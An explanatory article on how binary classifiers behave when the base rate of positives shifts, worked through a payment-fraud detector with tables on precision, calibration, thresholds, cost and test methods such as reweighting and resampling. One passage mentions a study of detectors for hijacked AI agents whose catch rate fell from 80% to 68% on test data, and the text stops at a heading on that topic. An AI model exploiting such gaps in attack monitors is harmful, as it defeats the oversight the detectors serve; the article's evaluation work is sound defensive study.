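# Classifiers under a changing base rate: failure, testing, correction and headroom

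## What is a shift in the base rate, and what does it leave unchanged?

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, positive and negative. The positives are often the rare cases people are looking for, such as fraudulent payments, sick patients or faulty parts. The base rate is the share of cases that are truly positive. Doctors call it prevalence, and statisticians call it the class prior. People fit a classifier to past data and choose its settings to suit the base rate in that data, but the rate can change once the classifier is in use, sometimes tenfold.

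*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes an imaginary clinic that trains a model in August to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have the disease, and for several months the model predicts pneumonia in roughly 0.1% of new patients. In January it predicts pneumonia in 5%. The model is the same, so the patients must have changed. But the true rate may well be higher than 5%, because a model that learned from the earlier population should lean towards "healthy" in doubtful cases. Only some of what the clinic knew about its model in August still holds in January, and working out which parts do requires a few definitions.

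### A fraud detector on an ordinary day

A payment company screens 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 0.2%, or 2,000, are fraudulent. Its detector gives each payment a score, here a probability of fraud between 0 and 1, and flags every payment whose score is above a fixed number, the threshold. A lower threshold catches more fraud and bothers more honest customers. At the company's threshold the detector flags 80% of the frauds and 0.5% of the legitimate payments, which gives four outcomes:

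| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 caught (true positives) | 4,990 false alarms (false positives) | 6,590 |
| Not flagged | 400 missed (false negatives) | 993,010 passed (true negatives) | 993,410 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall, also known as the true-positive rate, is the share of positives that the detector flags, here 1,600 of 2,000, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, here 4,990 of 998,000, or 0.5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, here 1,600 of 6,590, or about 24%. About three in four alerts are false because legitimate payments outnumber frauds 499 to one, so even a 0.5% false-positive rate produces more false alerts than true ones.

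Two other common measures, accuracy and F1, come from the same table. Accuracy, the share of all payments that the detector gets right, is 99.46%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.8%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is about 0.37. Neither measure accounts for how much money each kind of error costs. For this company a missed fraud costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, so the day's errors cost as much as 400 × 25 + 4,990 = 14,990 false alarms.

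The 0.2% is a round figure and is high for cards in general. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), which uses data from payment providers, puts fraud at 0.014% to 0.016% of European card payments by number in every half-year from 2022 to 2024.

A score can rank payments well and still be wrong as a probability. Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so one in ten payments with a score of 0.1 should be fraudulent. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, mention the forecast that gives every case the same score. A score of 0.002 for every payment would be perfectly calibrated here, but it wouldn't help distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. The company's detector separates the two classes far better, and its scores are calibrated at the 0.2% base rate.

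### Bayes' rule in odds form

The effect of the base rate is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so the odds that a random payment is fraudulent are 2,000 to 998,000, or 1 to 499. Bayes' rule then takes the form

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds of fraud before anyone looks at the payment. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is for a positive than for a negative. The classifier flags 80% of frauds and 0.5% of legitimate payments, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 160. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/499 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 160/499, or about 0.32. This is equivalent to a probability of 24%, the same as the precision given earlier.

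The same rule works for a single score. A score of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, and since the prior odds were 1 to 499, the evidence in that payment is about 55 times as probable for a fraud as for an honest purchase. The base rate affects the posterior odds only through the prior odds. The odds factor, r, is the new prior odds of a positive divided by the old. If the evidence in each payment favors fraud as strongly as it did before the base rate changed, every payment's posterior odds are multiplied by r.

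The costs of errors determine the threshold. Letting through a payment with fraud probability s has an expected cost of 25s, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − s. The company has put its threshold where the two are equal, at s = 1/26, or about 0.038.

### Label shift and its neighbours

"If the evidence means what it used to" is a strong condition, and it has a formal version. Write x for the features of a payment (amount, time, merchant, the card's history) and y for its class. Then p(y) gives the base rate, and p(x|y) describes what frauds look like and what legitimate payments look like. Label shift is a move from a population p to a population q in which

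q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x|y) = p(x|y).

When the base rate shifts, fraud becomes more or less common, but frauds as a group look the way they did, and so do honest payments. The literature has too many names for this. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, prefer "prior probability shift" and list "target shift", "class-prior change" and "global drift" among the others. They also clear up a confusion over p(y|x), the probability that a payment with given features is fraudulent. This probability changes even though what counts as fraud does not, because by Bayes' rule it depends partly on the base rate.

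In covariate shift, by contrast, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. Customers might start making more late-night purchases, for example, while the risk of fraud in a given kind of late-night purchase stays the same. The overall fraud rate can still rise because risky kinds of payment have become more common, so a change in the base rate doesn't by itself establish label shift. Lipton and colleagues show how wrongly assuming covariate shift can mislead. If a cough is the only feature, the assumption implies that a patient with a cough is equally likely to have pneumonia all year, which is false in an epidemic. In concept shift, the relation between features and class changes, as when fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary shopping. Label shift and covariate shift can both hold at once if the features determine the class with certainty, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out.

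### Why the assumption is plausible when the class causes the features

The best general reason to expect label shift is causal. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses handwriting as an example. A person's intention to write a 7 produces a hand movement, which produces an image. The class therefore causes the features, and p(x|y) describes the mechanism. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that such a mechanism carries no information about how often its cause occurs. If people begin to write more 7s, there is no reason to expect the 7s to look different. Where the features cause the class, the mechanism is p(y|x), and the same assumption leads us to expect covariate shift. They present this as an assumption about how nature usually works and do not prove it.

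An earlier dispute shows why it matters whether the class causes the features or the features cause the class. Geoff Webb and Kai Ming Ting had argued that a changed base rate would usually change recall and the false-positive rate too. Their example was a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and the day is free. If the golfer plays more often because the weather has improved, more of the days without golf are pleasant but busy, and a classifier that relies on the weather will raise false alarms on a larger share of them. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accept the point for golf, where the features cause the class, but deny that it applies where the class causes the features. When an infection spreads, more people have fevers and coughs, but the proportion of infected people with each symptom stays the same unless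 the infection mutates. Similarly, an ageing heater in a factory spoils the coating on more fluorescent tubes, but each spoiled tube looks like the earlier ones.

Fraud is mostly like the infection and heater examples. Fawcett and Flach describe mobile-phone fraud as a mixture of two largely unrelated populations, legitimate users and fraudsters. A promotion or a competitor's offer changes the number of legitimate users, and a security hole changes the number of fraudsters, but these changes need not affect how people in either group behave. Fawcett and Flach add that each population has subgroups, and if one subgroup grows faster than the rest, recall and the false-positive rate can change.

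### What stays and what moves

Under label shift, recall and the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold do not change. Lipton and colleagues prove this by noting that the detector's output depends on the class only through the features. Within each class, the features have the same distribution as before, so the outputs do too. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) states the result for any fixed function of the features. The result therefore covers the detector's scores as well as its flags, and so the whole ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies.

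Recall and the false-positive rate each come from a single column of the table of outcomes. The base rate sets the relative size of the columns, so any measure that combines the columns must change when the base rate does.

| Quantity | At a 0.2% base rate | When the base rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | same |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | same |
| ROC curve | | same |
| Precision | 24% | rises |
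| Alerts per day | 6,590 | rise |
| Accuracy | 99.46% | falls |
| F1 | 0.37 | rises |
| Calibration | good | scores too low |
| Daily cost of errors | 14,990 | rises |
| Best threshold on the existing score | 0.038 | falls |

These effects are large. The same detector would have a precision of about 77% at a base rate of 2% and about 3% at a base rate of 0.02%. González and colleagues note that a classifier cannot in general be calibrated on two samples with different base rates, so losing calibration after a shift does not mean the classifier was badly built. The last row leads to the definition of regret, which is the extra cost of using a fixed threshold instead of the best threshold for the actual base rate.

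Measures that change with the base rate also make comparisons unreliable. Flores and colleagues warn that it is generally meaningless to compare accuracies across samples with different prevalences, and F1 can mislead even on a single sample. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) compares a plain baseline with models that draw on a language model's knowledge, using a diabetes dataset whose base rate is 21.2% in the training data and 49.5% in the test data. At the usual threshold of 0.5, one of the knowledge-assisted models beat the baseline by 0.089 in F1, a statistically significant gain. The gain disappeared when each model's threshold was chosen on the training data. On the test data, both models reached their best F1 well below 0.5, and at 0.5 the baseline's F1 had already dropped from its peak while the other model's had not. The features also shifted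 in this dataset, but the apparent improvement came from the threshold.

### Where shifts come from

Attack waves change the base rate, and so do filters upstream of the detector. Visa counted 35% more account enumeration, the automated guessing of card details, in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Nairametrics' *Visa Report* (2026). Fraud losses from details obtained this way nevertheless fell by 21.4%, partly because Visa blocked three times as many attempts as in the previous half-year. A detector further down the line could therefore have met less of this fraud even as attackers sent more of it. With less fraud reaching it, an old detector can be left with poor precision because a new upstream filter works well.

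The base rate also shifts when the number of negatives changes with the season. Lucas and Jurgovsky (2020), in *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning*, note that cardholders' habits change over the year, and a holiday rush of honest shopping lowers the base rate even if the number of frauds stays the same. Entering a new market can shift the base rate more. In the EBA and ECB figures, card fraud rates are about seventeen times higher when the other party is outside the European Economic Area than for domestic payments. Few of these are pure cases of label shift, since holiday shoppers and foreign merchants also bring transactions with new features.

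Rebalanced training data, where the builders cause the shift themselves, comes closest to the pure case. Many learning algorithms perform poorly when positives are very rare, so a common remedy, undersampling, discards legitimate payments until the two classes are equal in number. If the discarding is random, p(x|y) stays the same and only the base rate changes. A detector trained this way on the company's payments would be trained at odds of 1 to 1 and then used at odds of 1 to 499. Even a model with no training data for the task has a built-in base rate. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) calls this the implicit prior and estimates it from the average probability the model gives to a set of sample cases.

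### Headroom

Some of these changes come with notice, and others show up only once the alerts have piled up. Headroom is the range of base rates over which a detector and its review process stay within stated limits without anyone changing them. The review process belongs in the definition because, as Lucas and Jurgovsky point out, investigators can check only so many alerts. The owner of the system has to state the limits, which might be a maximum number of alerts a day, a minimum precision or a maximum cost. Under label shift each of them translates into a limit on the base rate. The share of payments that the detector flags is

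recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p),

where p is the base rate. That share grows with p, so a cap on alerts sets the highest base rate the system can bear. Precision shrinks as p shrinks, so a floor under precision sets the lowest.

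## What goes wrong in a fixed detector when the share of positives changes?

Suppose an attack raises the payment company's fraud rate from 0.2% to 2%, or a new filter upstream lowers it to 0.02%, and the detector stays the same. Under label shift, it still flags 80% of the frauds and 0.5% of the legitimate payments, so we can use these rates and the new fraud rate to calculate what share of the flagged payments are fraudulent.

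| | Lull (0.02%) | Ordinary day (0.2%) | Surge (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Caught | 160 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Missed | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
| False alarms | 4,999 | 4,990 | 4,900 |
| Alerts | 5,159 | 6,590 | 20,900 |
| Precision | 3% | 24% | 77% |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy | 99.50% | 99.46% | 99.11% |
| Cost of errors (in false alarms) | 5,999 | 14,990 | 104,900 |

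The surge is the more dangerous of the two because the usual metrics improve or hold steady while losses grow. Precision rises from one real alert in four to three in four, F1 doubles, and recall doesn't change. But the company misses 4,000 frauds a day instead of 400, so its losses from missed fraud rise tenfold and the total cost of its errors rises sevenfold. A team that watched only precision could reasonably conclude that the detector had improved. The missed frauds are among the unflagged payments, which nobody reviews. About one in 2,500 of these is fraudulent on an ordinary day, compared with about one in 245 in the surge.

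During the lull, the company is better off, but the detector looks broken. Fraud has fallen by 90% and errors cost less than half as much as before, yet reviewers now go through 32 alerts for each fraud they find, compared with four on an ordinary day. Alerts have fallen by only 22% because most were already false alarms. There would still be about 5,000 a day even if fraud stopped altogether.

### Wrong probabilities

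The company's scores were accurate probabilities at a base rate of 0.2%. At 2%, the odds factor r is 1/49 divided by 1/499, or about 10.2, so every payment's odds of being fraudulent are about 10.2 times the odds given by its score. For a payment with a score of 0.10, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 1.13 to 1, which is a probability of 0.53. At 0.02%, the odds factor is about 0.1, and the same payment has a probability of only 0.011.

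The ranking of the payments doesn't change, so a company that reviewed its 5,000 highest scores each day would review the same kinds of payment as before. The errors arise when the company uses the score as a probability. If it forecasts its losses by multiplying each payment's score by its amount, this payment's contribution is five times too small in the surge and nine times too large in the lull. The size of the error also varies with the score. In the surge, a score of 0.01 should be about 0.09, while a score of 0.90 should be 0.99. The company can correct the scores by multiplying their odds by a constant, but not by multiplying the scores themselves by one.

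Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured this failure and two others separately on 30 medical image tasks. They compared neural networks' results on balanced data with their results on samples in which the most common class was up to ten times as common as the rarest. With two classes, a ratio of ten changes the odds tenfold, about as much as the surge or the lull does. Calibration generally got worse as the samples became less balanced. Of 53 papers they reviewed that had used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early neoplasia (abnormal growth) in the oesophagus, still describes prevalence shift as a problem that common ways of developing models don't address well enough.

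### A threshold in the wrong place

A missed fraud still costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, so the detector should still flag payments whose probability of fraud is above 1/26. But a score of 1/26 no longer corresponds to that probability. In the surge, a payment scoring just below the threshold has a 29% chance of being fraudulent. The detector lets it through at an expected cost of 7.2 false alarms, when flagging it would have an expected cost of 0.7. In the lull, a payment scoring just above the threshold has a 0.4% chance of being fraudulent. The detector flags it at an expected cost of about 1 false alarm, when letting it through would have an expected cost of about 0.1.

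The fixed threshold is responsible for only part of the 104,900 cost in the surge. With ten times as much fraud, costs would be higher than on an ordinary day even with the best threshold. Regret is the difference between the cost at the fixed threshold and the cost at the best one. It depends on how many frauds and how many honest payments have scores a little below 0.038, so two detectors with identical figures in the table above could have quite different regret.

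Godau and colleagues found the same problem in their 24 two-class tasks. Thresholds they had tuned on the development data were no longer the best after the class shares changed. When they recalibrated the scores to the new shares and applied the standard decision rule, errors fell by an average of 25% compared with leaving the scores alone. That figure counts every error equally, so it is a poor guide for a company whose two kinds of error differ in cost by a factor of 25.

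### A different workload

The workload would change even if the scores and the threshold were both right. The surge raises the number of alerts from 6,590 to 20,900 a day, and the increase is all real fraud, since there are slightly fewer false alarms. The company can't cut the queue back to its old length without giving up fraud that the detector has found. Lowering the threshold to suit the new base rate would make the queue even longer. If reviewers can't keep up, some flagged frauds will go through anyway, and the company's real recall will be below 80%.

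### Figures that do not carry over

A precision measured at one base rate is a poor forecast of precision at another. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, were able to measure just how poor. Their detector scans the prices of S&P 500 futures for the sudden moves that follow economic announcements, and official records show which announcements really happened. They ran it on three sets of dates:

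| Dates | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve's meeting days | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs figures) | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month (inflation figures) | 10.5% | 18% |

Averaging the first two precisions would have predicted about 95% for the third set, roughly five times the measured 18.3%. Bayes' rule gave 17.7%. This slightly overstates the formula's accuracy in practice, because Huang and colleagues used the recall measured on each set of dates. Recall fell from 90% on the Federal Reserve's days to about 66% on the inflation dates, and a forecaster would not know the 66% in advance. But even with the average recall of the other two sets, the formula gives about 20%, which is still far closer to the measured precision than 95%.

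The perfect result on the Federal Reserve's days means very little, because every one of those days had a real announcement and the detector could not raise a false alarm. Huang and colleagues calculate that its false-positive rate was 36%. Combining the three sets doesn't help either, since the overall precision of 41% doesn't describe any of them.

When Godau and colleagues left the scores unadjusted, F1 differed by as much as 0.46 and accuracy by as much as 0.18 between the balanced data and the shifted samples. Balanced accuracy (the average of the recalls on each class) and the area under the ROC curve carried over reliably to the shifted samples.

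Precision can drop for reasons other than a change in the base rate. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, ran a fixed anomaly detector on four successive periods of transactions. Between the first and last periods, the fraud rate fell from 4.32% to 3.75%, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall, fell by 46%. The change in fraud rate multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.86. Under label shift, that can reduce precision at any given recall by at most 14%, so most of the drop must have another cause. The likelier explanation is that the distributions of more than half of the features also changed.

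Evidence from Belgian card data is less conclusive. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) tested fraud classifiers on five separate weeks in 2015. The area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.13 to 0.29, while the area under the ROC curve stayed between 0.91 and 0.97. A changing base rate would produce this pattern, but Lucas and colleagues don't give the weekly fraud rates, and they trained a new model for each test.

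### How far real fraud rates move

A tenfold change in the fraud rate would be extraordinary across all of a continent's payments. The EBA and ECB found that fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of European payments from 2022 to 2024. Fraud in particular kinds of payment varies more. In the same data, direct-debit fraud tripled from €36 million in 2023 to €112 million in 2024. In the UK, the number of authorised push payment scams, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money, fell by 20% in 2024, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. UK fraud of all kinds then rose by 11% in 2025, as Tennant reports in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*. Changes of that size matter much less than the surge and the lull in the example.

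Japan's online brokers had a far steeper rise. The Financial Services Agency's *インターネット取引サービスへの不正アクセス・不正取引の発生状況* (2026), a monthly table from the financial regulator, counts unauthorised trades in hijacked customer accounts. There were 34 in February 2025, 935 in March and 3,027 in April, almost ninety times the February figure. The number fell to 195 in September and 116 in December, and was 102 in June 2026. The table doesn't give the total number of trades, but legitimate trading can hardly have grown ninetyfold in two months, so the share of unauthorised trades almost certainly rose too. A detector tuned in February would have faced a much higher share of fraud by April and, if retuned then, probably a much lower one by September.

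The regulator made phishing-resistant logins mandatory on October 15, 2025, according to notes of a meeting with the securities industry (Financial Services Agency, 2025). By then, unauthorised trades had already fallen by more than 90% from their peak, so the rule itself can't account for most of the fall, though some brokers may have introduced the logins before the deadline. The early figures were also too low. A questioner at a May 2025 press conference cited 3,505 unauthorised trades for January to April (Financial Services Agency, 2025), but the later table lists 4,065 for the same months.

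Card testing (also called account enumeration) also comes in waves. Worldwide, the number of these transactions rose by 22% from the first half of 2024 to the second and peaked in November, according to Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025). A single merchant can be hit much harder than the global total suggests. Visa's monitoring programme sets the limit for a merchant at 300,000 such attempts, making up 20% of its authorisation requests (Visa, 2025). That share is a hundred times the ordinary fraud rate in the example. The 20% is a limit rather than a measurement, but Visa would have little reason to set it there if merchants never came near it.

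The value of fraud can rise much faster than its base rate. In Ireland, the value of fraudulent payments rose by 27% in 2025, while their number rose only marginally and stayed at about one payment in 10,000, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). A detector's probabilities could have remained accurate that year. But missing the average fraud cost more, which is a reason to lower the threshold even when the base rate doesn't change.

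### A case where the class mix hardly mattered

In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a large change in the training class mix had almost no effect on accuracy. They trained three generative models, one each on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, and used them to produce new images. These models give an exact probability density for any image, so they could use Bayes' rule to calculate the true probability of each class, which nobody can do for ordinary photographs. They then trained classifiers on 5,000 of these images in various mixes and tested every classifier on the same balanced set of 2,000. Changing the training mix from equal thirds to 70%, 20% and 10% lowered accuracy from 97.67% to 97.38%, not much more than the variation between repeated runs. Heavy noise in the training images, with balanced classes, lowered it to 77%.

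This is good evidence that a classifier can keep its ability to tell classes apart when the class mix changes. It is compatible with the failures above, given the classes, the size of the shift and the measure used in the experiment. The animals are very easy to tell apart. A perfect classifier would get only 0.23% of the images wrong, so for nearly every image the evidence overwhelmingly favors one class. The new mix changes the odds between the most common class and the rarest by a factor of seven, and a perfect classifier would change its answer between those two only where the evidence favored the rarer one by less than seven to one. Few images are that ambiguous. Fraudulent and honest payments overlap much more, and the company's detector misses one fraud in five. The shift was also fairly moderate, as the rarest animal still made up a tenth of the training images, fifty times the share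 of fraud on an ordinary day.

Accuracy can also hide large changes in precision and cost. The payment company's accuracy differs by less than 0.4 percentage points between the lull and the surge, while its precision rises from 3% to 77% and its costs rise more than seventeenfold. Accuracy on a balanced test is the average of the recalls on each class, so it wouldn't change for a fixed detector under label shift. It changed slightly in Khorasani and colleagues' study because they trained a new classifier for each mix. They did not measure precision on a class that had become rare, or weight some errors more heavily than others.

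Accuracy on held-out images with the same mix as the training data rose from 98.2% to 98.8% as the mix went from equal thirds to 70%, 20% and 10%, while accuracy on the balanced test fell. Both changes are small, but anyone who saw only the results for the matching mix would have thought the classifier was improving.

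## How can a detector be tested at base rates it has not met?

Nobody has to wait for a surge to find out how a fixed detector will do in one. Under label shift, recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the base rate, so a tester can measure both on the labelled data at hand and calculate the rest for any base rate. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fix the threshold without looking at the test data.
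2. Run the detector on labelled positives and negatives that played no part in building it, and record its recall and false-positive rate.
3. Choose a grid of base rates, from the lowest that seems possible to the highest, and calculate precision, alerts per thousand cases and cost at each.

The first step is easy to skip by accident. Researchers often report figures such as "precision at 90% recall", using the threshold that gives 90% recall on the test data. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, advise against such figures for systems that have to make decisions, because nobody can choose a threshold that way in practice. They recommend testing the decision rule along with the rest of the system. In a study of hijacked AI agents, described below, a threshold that caught 80% of the attacks in the training data caught only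 68% of those in the test data. Anyone who had set the threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the test data would have missed this drop. When the test compares several models, *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* recommends tuning every model's threshold, including the baseline's, and using only data from the original population to do so.

### The grid

At a base rate of q, with FPR for the false-positive rate,

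precision = q · recall / (q · recall + (1 − q) · FPR).

The denominator is the share of all cases that the detector flags, so multiplying it by 1,000 gives the alerts per thousand. For the payment company, whose missed frauds cost 25 times as much as false alarms, the cost per thousand payments is 1,000 × (25 · q · (1 − recall) + (1 − q) · FPR). With the company's recall of 80% and false-positive rate of 0.5%, the grid looks like this:

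| Base rate | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 | Cost per 1,000 (in false alarms) | Cost per 1,000 if nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 3% | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.05% | 7% | 5.4 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 5.8 | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.2% | 24% | 6.6 | 15.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.5% | 45% | 9.0 | 30.0 | 125.0 |
| 1% | 62% | 13.0 | 55.0 | 250.0 |
| 2% | 77% | 20.9 | 104.9 | 500.0 |

A cost is hard to judge on its own, so the last column follows Ferrer (2022), *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, and divides the cost of the detector's decisions by the cost of the best constant decision, which here is to let every payment through. On an ordinary day the ratio is 0.3, so the detector saves 70% of what fraud would otherwise cost. In the lull it is 1.2, so the company would lose less by switching the detector off. The two costs are equal when about one payment in 4,000 is fraudulent.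 Ferrer points out that the ratio never exceeds 1 when the threshold suits the current costs and base rate. The high ratio in the lull is therefore due to the threshold, and the detector can still tell fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

Ferrer also shows that this ratio depends on the base rate and the costs only through the odds of a positive multiplied by the relative cost of missing one. The row for 2% therefore also gives the ratio at today's base rate if a missed fraud cost as much as about 255 false alarms instead of 25. A company that is unsure of its costs can use the same grid to see how the ratio changes with them.

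The test data must contain enough negatives to estimate the false-positive rate reliably. Huang and colleagues, whose detector looked perfect on the Federal Reserve's meeting days, call validation at a high base rate "close to no evidence" about performance at a low one. They also simulated two detectors whose settings both looked strict. One used the same rule as their real detector, whose 36% false-positive rate came from a missing correction for the length of the time window. The other had a false-positive rate of 0.27%. When 2% of the windows contained real events, the detectors' precisions were 5% and 88%. If 90% had contained events, the formula for precision would put both above 95%, and a tester who looked only at precision might well have missed the error.

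### Reweighting the test data

The grid needs only two rates, but some measures, such as the average error of the probabilities, use every score. To estimate any averaged measure at a new base rate, q, from test data with base rate q0, a tester can weight each positive by q/q0 and each negative by (1 − q)/(1 − q0), then take the average as usual. The weights reproduce the effect of label shift, which multiplies the frequency of every kind of fraud by q/q0 and that of every kind of honest payment by (1 − q)/(1 − q0).

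The company would test for the surge on a day of ordinary data by giving each fraud a weight of 10 and each honest payment a weight of about 0.98. The 1,600 caught frauds then count as 16,000 and the 4,990 false alarms as 4,900, the same figures as in the surge. For the lull, the weights are 0.1 and about 1.002. In both cases the weights average 1 over the test set, so the weighted total equals the actual number of payments.

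Flores and colleagues give these weights for accuracy and for net benefit, a measure from medicine that accounts for how harmful each kind of error is. They also adjust each score to the new base rate before applying the threshold, so their figures describe a corrected detector. A test of a fixed detector leaves the scores and threshold unchanged. Calculating the expected loss both ways is useful because the difference estimates regret if the original scores were calibrated.

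Precision is a ratio of two weighted counts, not an average over cases. If the test data contain TP true positives and FP false positives, precision at the new base rate is TP / (TP + FP/r), where r is the odds factor. For the surge, that is 1,600 / (1,600 + 4,990/10.2), or 77%.

Ferrer and colleagues say that test data should be as similar as possible to the data the system will be used on. Reweighting relaxes this rule, because the test frauds should still resemble future frauds, and the honest payments future honest payments, but the proportions don't have to match. They usually shouldn't, since a random sample of 10,000 payments would contain only about 20 frauds, far too few to measure recall well.

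### Resampling

The other way to reach a new base rate is to build test sets that have it, by leaving out or repeating cases. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* did this for RARE25, a competition to detect early neoplasia in the oesophagus. The test data had 23,176 images without neoplasia and 3,232 with it, a base rate of 12%, but the organisers expected about 1% in routine checks. They built 1,000 test sets, each with all the normal images and about 232 randomly drawn positive ones. At 90% recall, the winning team's precision was 32% on the full data and 3.5% on the resampled sets, or about 28 false alarms for each real finding. Its area under the ROC curve, 0.920, does not show how common these false alarms are.

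The organisers could have got almost the same answer without resampling. A precision of 32% at a base rate of 12% implies that a positive image is about 3.4 times as likely to be flagged as a normal one, which gives a precision of 3.3% at a base rate of one in 100. The small difference may come from recalculating the threshold for 90% recall in every draw.

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) deliberately made this comparison in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, using card payments with a fraud rate of 0.17%. They calculated average precision (explained below) at several other base rates, both with a formula and by randomly thinning the test data 1,000 times. The formula agreed closely with the mean of the random draws. Individual draws scattered around it because a draw can happen to drop more hard cases or more easy ones.

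Resampling is the standard method in research on quantification, the task of estimating what share of a sample is positive. González and colleagues trace it to George Forman, who named the task in 2005 and proposed testing methods on samples with deliberately varied base rates. Researchers now call this the artificial-prevalence protocol. Moreo picks a base rate at random between 0 and 1, draws a sample of 250 cases with that share of positives, and repeats this 100 times. *QuaPy* (2021), which describes a software package for quantification, uses evenly spaced base rates instead, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) draws ten test sets at each base rate, without using any case twice in the same set.

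Critics of the protocol object that many of these base rates would rarely occur. *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020) answers that testing on natural samples instead would need a thousand or more separate datasets, which are nearly impossible to find. That is a good defence for a method that should work at any base rate between 0 and 1, but the objection is stronger for a fraud detector. All the base rates in the payment company's grid lie between the first two points of QuaPy's example, and a sample of 250 payments at 0.2% would contain 0.5 frauds on average. A grid for rare positives should multiply the base rate at each step, roughly doubling it as the grid above does, and should stop at the highest rate anyone thinks possible.

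Quantification researchers still have a good reason to resample, because a quantifier takes a whole sample as its input and so has to be tested on whole samples. The same goes for any part of a detection system that responds to the day's cases as a group, such as a review queue that fills up or a threshold that moves with the number of alerts. For a fixed detector that scores one case at a time, the weights give the same answer on average as resampling, with less noise. Repeating positives to reach a high base rate can also make the results look too good. Ferrer and colleagues warn that if someone duplicates cases before splitting the data, copies of the same case can end up in both the training and the test set.

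Neither method checks whether label shift is the right assumption. Both reuse the old frauds and honest payments and change only their proportions, so they can't show what happens when fraudsters also change their behaviour.

### Average precision at a reference rate

Average precision measures how well a detector ranks cases overall, which precision at one threshold doesn't. Fraud teams often prefer it to the area under the ROC curve because it gives more weight to false alarms. To calculate it, a tester lowers the threshold step by step from the highest score to the lowest, multiplies each rise in recall by the precision at that point, and adds up the products. A detector that scores cases at random has an average precision of about the base rate, so 0.2 is poor on balanced data but good when 0.2% of cases are positive.

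Siblini and colleagues remove this dependence by choosing a reference base rate and, at every step of the calculation, using the precision the detector would have at that rate. They call the result calibrated average precision, though "calibrated" means something different here than it does for scores. To test the measure, they generated a million cases at a time from two overlapping bell curves and lowered the base rate from 50% to 0.1%. Ordinary average precision fell steeply even though the best possible classifier stayed the same, while the calibrated version barely changed. In a second experiment, they moved the curves closer together, making the classes harder to tell apart, and varied the base rate at random. The calibrated measure declined smoothly, while the ordinary one fluctuated.

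This is useful when a detector's results get worse and nobody knows why. Siblini and colleagues show a fraud system whose average precision and fraud rate declined together, so the drop in average precision might have come from the lower base rate, a change in the payments, or both. The same problem affects F1 in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular fake-news dataset. The audit tests detectors on articles from new sources and later dates, but both splits also change the share of fake articles, so it resamples its test sets to a common base rate before comparing results.

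The right reference rate depends on the purpose. For monitoring, Siblini and colleagues suggest the average of past rates. For a contract, the supplier and the client can agree on a rate in advance, so that a wave of attacks or a holiday doesn't decide whether the supplier has met its target. Before a detector is launched, Siblini and colleagues suggest testing it at the lowest rate expected, to see the worst case for precision. The payment company's costs and alerts, however, are highest at the highest rate in the grid.

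They also warn against using 50% out of habit. At that rate, the payment detector's precision would be over 99%, because false alarms would barely affect it. On four datasets with less than 1% positives, calibrated measures with a 50% reference ranked models more like the area under the ROC curve than like ordinary average precision. The reference rate can also change which detector ranks first. In RARE25, the team with the best average precision on the full data almost never came first on the resampled sets. Rankings can change because average precision combines many levels of recall, and their relative influence changes with the base rate. They can't change with precision at a fixed recall, because the detector with the lower false-positive rate is ahead at every base rate.

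### Detectors of hijacked AI agents

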